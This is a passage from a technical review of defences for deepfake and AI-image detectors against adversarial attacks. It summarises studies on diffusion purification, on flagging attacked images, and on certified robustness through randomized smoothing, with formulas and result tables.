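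Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, tested how much of the remaining protection comes from randomness. When the attacker knew the random numbers the defence would use, accuracy under PGD fell from 71.9% to 23.7%. On ImageNet at 4/255, it fell from 63.7% to 29.5% under BPDA. They regard the lower figures as the actual robustness and the difference as a result of hidden gradients.

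That slightly understates the protection from a defence that draws new random numbers for every file, because the attacker has to find a change that works for most draws. The figures near 46% describe this case better, although someone who can submit the same fake repeatedly gets another chance to evade detection with each new draw.

Liu and Wei also found that purification doesn't restore the original image. On CIFAR-10, attacked images were a Euclidean distance of about 1.1 from the clean ones before purification and 3.6 after it. Purification protects the classifier through compression. With the random numbers fixed, it pulled slightly different versions of an image into a region about a quarter of the original radius, which makes them less likely to cross a decision boundary. Unlike object classifiers, deepfake detectors usually can't tolerate a change three times as large as the attack's.

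Another drawback of diffusion models is the computation they need, which is typically about ten times as much as for purifiers that compress and rebuild the image, according to *Keep It Real*. TRIM needs at most one more pass through the detector.

### Flagging attacked images

A less ambitious defence only flags an image as attacked and leaves a person to decide whether it is fake. A mistaken flag then leads to an unnecessary review instead of reversing a correct verdict. Kim, Kim and Woo (2026), in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, tried several ways of doing this on 1,002 fake faces they had attacked at 2/255 for a competition.

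They first cropped each image in three ways and recorded how each of eight detectors' scores changed. A classifier trained on those 24 changes separated attacked from unattacked fakes with an AUC of 0.981. But JPEG compression changed the scores in much the same way. On the competition's test images, the false alarm rate was about 7% when the estimated JPEG quality was 90 or more and 87% when it was below 50.

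Next they looked for outliers in feature space. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features z are from the average μ of a class, allowing for the usual spread Σ of the features:

d = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Combining the distances from five layers of a DINOv2 backbone gave an AUC of 1.000 in a pilot with 100 images of each kind. But on the full test set of 24,404 images, the method flagged nothing, and it missed all 1,002 of the study's own attacked images.

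Part of this failure came from the procedure. Kim and colleagues recalculated the averages and spreads on the larger, more varied collection, which made the typical distance 6.75 times as large, but they kept a decision boundary learned from the pilot. The procedure can't be the whole problem, because none of five attempted repairs, including new thresholds, caught more than 4.4% of the attacked images.

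Their most successful signal was how much the detector's raw score changed after a simple form of purification that replaces each pixel with the median of its 3-by-3 neighbourhood. Attack noise depends on exact pixel patterns, so smoothing should change an attacked image's score more than an ordinary image's.

Kim and colleagues compared six detectors that share a CLIP backbone but were fine-tuned differently. The AUC in the table is the chance that a random attacked image's score changes more than a random unattacked image's score.

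| Detector | Part of the backbone fine-tuned | Their own attacked fakes | Other generated images | Face swaps | Face swaps after JPEG at quality 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | None | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| LoRA | Small added modules | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Full fine-tuning | All weights | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| GenD-CLIP | Normalisation layers | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
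| ForAda | Adapter modules | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| EFFORT | Part of each decomposed weight matrix | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.68 |

Kim and colleagues had expected the signal to be strongest in detectors that leave the backbone mostly intact. The linear probe fits that expectation, but LoRA changes only about 1% of the weights and did worse than full fine-tuning. EFFORT did best despite altering the backbone heavily. However, the linear probe, LoRA and full fine-tuning detectors were trained on the same data and EFFORT was not, so its advantage may come from its training data as well as its fine-tuning method.

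EFFORT's 0.98 may also be high because it was one of the 12 detectors that Kim and colleagues attacked to make those images. None of the other five detectors in the table was among the 12. Smoothing may mainly expose attacks on the same detector that measures the change. That can't be the full explanation, because the linear probe reached 0.91 without being a target, and ForAda scored poorly on images from attacks that did target it.

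Even an AUC of 0.89 may be too low for routine screening. If the score changes of attacked and unattacked images followed normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold with a 1% false alarm rate would catch only about 28% of attacked images. Compression also weakens the signal. For face swaps, EFFORT's AUC was 0.85 at JPEG quality 95 but 0.47 at quality 70, which is no better than guessing. Combining several filters helped at quality 80 but not at 70 or below.

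Kim and colleagues didn't test an attack on the signal itself, and they acknowledge that an image designed against EFFORT might evade both the detector and the flag. Such an attack would have to keep the score nearly the same before and after smoothing. A small median filter barely changes most images, so the BPDA approximation that fails on diffusion models would probably work well here.

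## Can robustness be guaranteed without adversarial training?

Robustness can be guaranteed without adversarial training, but only against changes much smaller than those in most studies of deepfake detectors. The main method, randomized smoothing, adds heavy noise to many copies of an image, classifies each one, and returns the most common answer. The noise may hide the traces that detectors rely on, and nobody seems to have published a deepfake detector with such a guarantee.

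### How a vote becomes a guarantee

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turned ordinary classifiers into "smoothed" ones. A smoothed classifier adds fresh random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. Cohen and colleagues also trained the classifier on noisy images, which is ordinary augmentation, but the guarantee comes from taking the most common answer across the noisy copies.

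For a detector with two possible answers, let p be a lower limit on the probability that a noisy copy gets the majority answer. No change with a Euclidean length below R can then alter the result of the vote, where

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that cuts off the top 1 − p of a normal distribution. It is 0 for p = 0.5 and 2.33 for p = 0.99, so with σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99 the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58.

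The formula works because changing the image shifts all its noisy copies together, without changing how they are spread around it. Suppose the detector labels 99% of a fake's noisy copies "fake". The attacker's best case is that the other 1% all lie beyond a flat boundary and the attacker moves the image straight towards it. The noise in that direction follows a bell curve, so a boundary that cuts off 1% of the copies is 2.33 standard deviations from the image. To change the majority label, the attacker has to move the image to that boundary. If the mislabelled copies are arranged in any other way, the attacker has to move the image at least as far.

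This argument holds for any detector design and any method of finding the change. It therefore covers adaptive attackers who have the weights, the code and unlimited computing time, as long as they can't predict the noise.

The guarantee is statistical, because nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated p from 100,000 noisy copies, with at most a 0.1% chance of overstating the radius. If about 99,100 copies get the same answer, the cautious estimate of p is 0.99. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) adds that the radius a program calculates may not be sound, because computers round numbers.

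A detector that calls every image fake has an unlimited radius on every real photograph, even though its answer is wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a radius of at least a given size. Certified accuracy is a lower limit on robust accuracy, whereas accuracy under any particular attack is an upper limit.

### How small the radius is

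The table gives the radius for different noise levels and vote shares. The last column is the largest radius that 100,000 copies can prove, even if they all get the same answer.

| Noise σ | p = 0.75 | p = 0.90 | p = 0.99 | All 100,000 copies agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 1.16 | 1.91 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.28 | 2.33 | 3.81 |

Changing all 150,528 colour values of a 224 by 224 image by 8/255 produces a change of length 8/255 × √150,528, or about 12.2, which is 21 times the radius of 0.58. Spread evenly over the image, a change of length 0.58 alters each colour value by only 0.38/255, less than half the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. Carlini and Farid's 2020 attack on CNN-F changed each colour value by at most one step, which gives a length of up to 1.52 on an image this size.

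The guarantee is more useful against changes to a small number of colour values. A radius of 0.58 covers a change of eight steps in about 340 values, or 148 steps in one. To cover a change of 8/255 in every value at p = 0.99, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 5.2, roughly five times the range from black to white.

A detector can be much more robust than its certificate shows. Smoothing doesn't change a linear detector's answers, and with an exact p the formula gives an image's true distance from the decision boundary. The fake in the earlier example, with a starting score of 2.94, is 7.6 from the boundary, just under the length of the 5/255 change that brought the detector to even odds. At σ = 0.25, practically every noisy copy would be classified as fake, but testing 100,000 copies would still certify a radius of only 0.95.

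### Would another kind of noise help?

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that changing the shape of the noise can't solve this problem. They considered symmetric noise that is independent and has the same distribution for each of the d colour values. For a two-answer detector, the largest change per colour value that the vote shares can guarantee is at most

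σ / √(2d(1 − p))

With σ = 0.25, p = 0.99 and a 224 by 224 image, this limit is about 1.2/255. Gaussian noise guarantees 0.38/255, so other noise of this kind could at most roughly triple that guarantee.

The proof relies on the same effect as the earlier coin-toss calculation. If an attacker raises each of an image's d colour values by ε, the total rises by ε × d, while independent noise with standard deviation σ typically changes the total by only σ × √d. The attacker's advantage therefore grows with the size of the image.

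Cohen and colleagues argued that larger images can tolerate more noise, because neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information. Kumar and colleagues confirmed that guarantees grew with image size for CIFAR-10 images at three resolutions. But at the same noise level, the guaranteed Euclidean radius was not much larger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, although ImageNet images have 49 times as many colour values. They point out that people usually use high-resolution images for tasks that need the detail. Detecting a generator's upsampling traces is probably such a task, because averaging neighbouring pixels removes the fine differences between them along with the noise.

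The proof doesn't cover methods that use more information than the vote shares, or noise that depends on the image.

### Adding a denoiser to an existing classifier

An ordinary classifier does badly on very noisy images, so smoothing originally required special training. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, avoided that training by combining a public diffusion model with a public image classifier. The diffusion model removes the noise from each noisy copy in a single step, and the classifier labels the result. The proof treats the two models together as one classifier, so the same formula applies. DiffPure also adds and removes noise, but it offers no certificate.

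The table shows results on ImageNet, including two later methods.

| Method | Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at radius 0.5 | Certified at radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 0.50 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.50 or 1.00, chosen per image | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% |
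| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 0.50 | 79% | 74% | 64% |

The zeros occur because testing a finite number of copies can prove robustness only up to a certain radius. Stronger noise increases that radius but lowers clean accuracy. The undefended classifier that Carlini and colleagues used had a clean accuracy of 88.6%.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) tries to ease this trade-off by choosing the noise level separately for each image. The proof still works if the chosen level is constant throughout the radius, so a second smoothed network chooses it. The reported relative gains of 8.6% and 17.1% at radii 0.5 and 1.0 are only over an earlier method that also varied the noise. In the same tests, a fixed σ of 0.5 scored 64.4% and 52.4%, better than the new method at both radii.

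*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* reports the highest certified accuracies in the table. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) looked for noise that would make the denoised image hardest to classify and trained the classifier on the results, which is a form of adversarial training. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 74% with this method and 68% with ordinary random noise in training. They tested only 100 images, so each figure could be off by about nine points.

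Results on CIFAR-10 allow a rough comparison with adversarial training at the same limit on perturbation size, a Euclidean norm of 0.5. The adversarially trained models in Bunzel's study averaged 91.8% clean and 76.4% robust accuracy. Carlini and colleagues reached 91.2% clean and 65.5% certified accuracy after fine-tuning their classifier on denoised images. The certified accuracy should hold against any attack within that limit, whereas a stronger attack could lower the robust accuracy of Bunzel's models.

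### Would a deepfake detector survive the noise?

A σ of 0.25 is 64/255, which is eight times the usual attack budget and 1.5 times the noise in the earlier DiffPure example. The four detectors that Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested were only 50% to 67% accurate on unattacked images cleaned with DiffPure. Denoising in a single step may not help, because Carlini and colleagues found that it produces images that are mostly faithful to the original but lack fine detail.

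Weaker noise would preserve more of the evidence but make the guarantee nearly useless. At σ = 8/255, even if the detector gives the same answer for 100,000 noisy copies of an image, the guaranteed radius is only 0.12, or less than a tenth of a step per colour value.

Detectors with large backbones may tolerate noise better, since Cozzolino and colleagues found that these detectors draw most of their evidence from low and middle frequencies. Averaging an 8-by-8 block of pixels reduces the standard deviation of independent noise from 64/255 to 8/255, so coarse evidence could survive. A developer could also fine-tune the detector on denoised images. Both ideas need testing on real detectors.

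Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, proved that tolerance to noise limits how well a detector can separate real images from fakes. They consider a detector whose answer stays the same at least 99% of the time when normal noise of size σ is added to its features. Let W be the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the features of real images to make them match those of fakes. The detector's AUC is then at most

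(ψ − ψ²/2)/0.99 + 0.515, where ψ = erf(W/(2√2 · σ))

The error function, erf, rises from 0 towards 1 as W grows relative to the noise. The limit on AUC is 0.97 when W is twice σ, 0.83 when they are equal, and 0.69 when W is half σ. As generators improve and W shrinks, a detector must therefore lose either accuracy or tolerance to noise.

Saberi and colleagues found the same trade-off in face-swap detectors trained on FaceForensics++, where the detectors that tolerated more noise had lower AUC. They added the noise to the features inside the networks, so the experiment doesn't show how much pixel noise a detector can withstand.

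### Computing time and undecided votes

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on one graphics processor to certify an image. A platform that did this for a million uploads a day would need almost 1,300 processors. But an operator can measure certified accuracy once on a test set and then run much smaller votes on uploads. A vote with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, so the same million uploads would need about two processors.

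When the program uses few copies, the vote is often too close to call and it gives no answer. This happened for 12% of ordinary images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can also cause this with a change slightly shorter than the guaranteed radius. A detector's operator would have to decide how to handle undecided files. Treating them as real would let attackers through, while treating them as fake would raise false alarms.

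### Changes that the guarantee doesn't cover

The certificate covers only total pixel changes within the radius, even if a larger change looks harmless. Rounding every colour value to a whole step moves a 224 by 224 image by about 0.44, which is most of a 0.58 radius. Ordinary JPEG compression or a slight crop will usually exceed the radius. The detector may still give the right answer then, but the certificate no longer guarantees it.

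Content edits, such as those in the attack by Abdullah and colleagues, are further outside the guarantee because they change many pixels by large amounts. The attacker also doesn't need to stay close to any fake that the detector has already caught.

### Certified tools related to deepfake detection

The certified methods most similar to a certified deepfake detector solve easier problems. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) uses the same radius formula for perceptual hashing, which recognises altered copies of a known image. If a submitted picture matches a registered one, no change within the radius can break the match. This could help a platform block known fakes but not new ones. *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (2024) concerns watermarks, which can identify an image only if somebody has added one.

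*Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) addresses detection of generated images but uses "certify" in a different sense. Its detector certifies an image as real if a generative model reconstructs it poorly, and can otherwise return no verdict. The threshold lets through at most 1% of the generated images used to set it. This controls the error rate on similar images but doesn't guarantee that attacks within a given radius will fail. Experiments by Jiang and colleagues also showed that attackers can manipulate reconstruction error.
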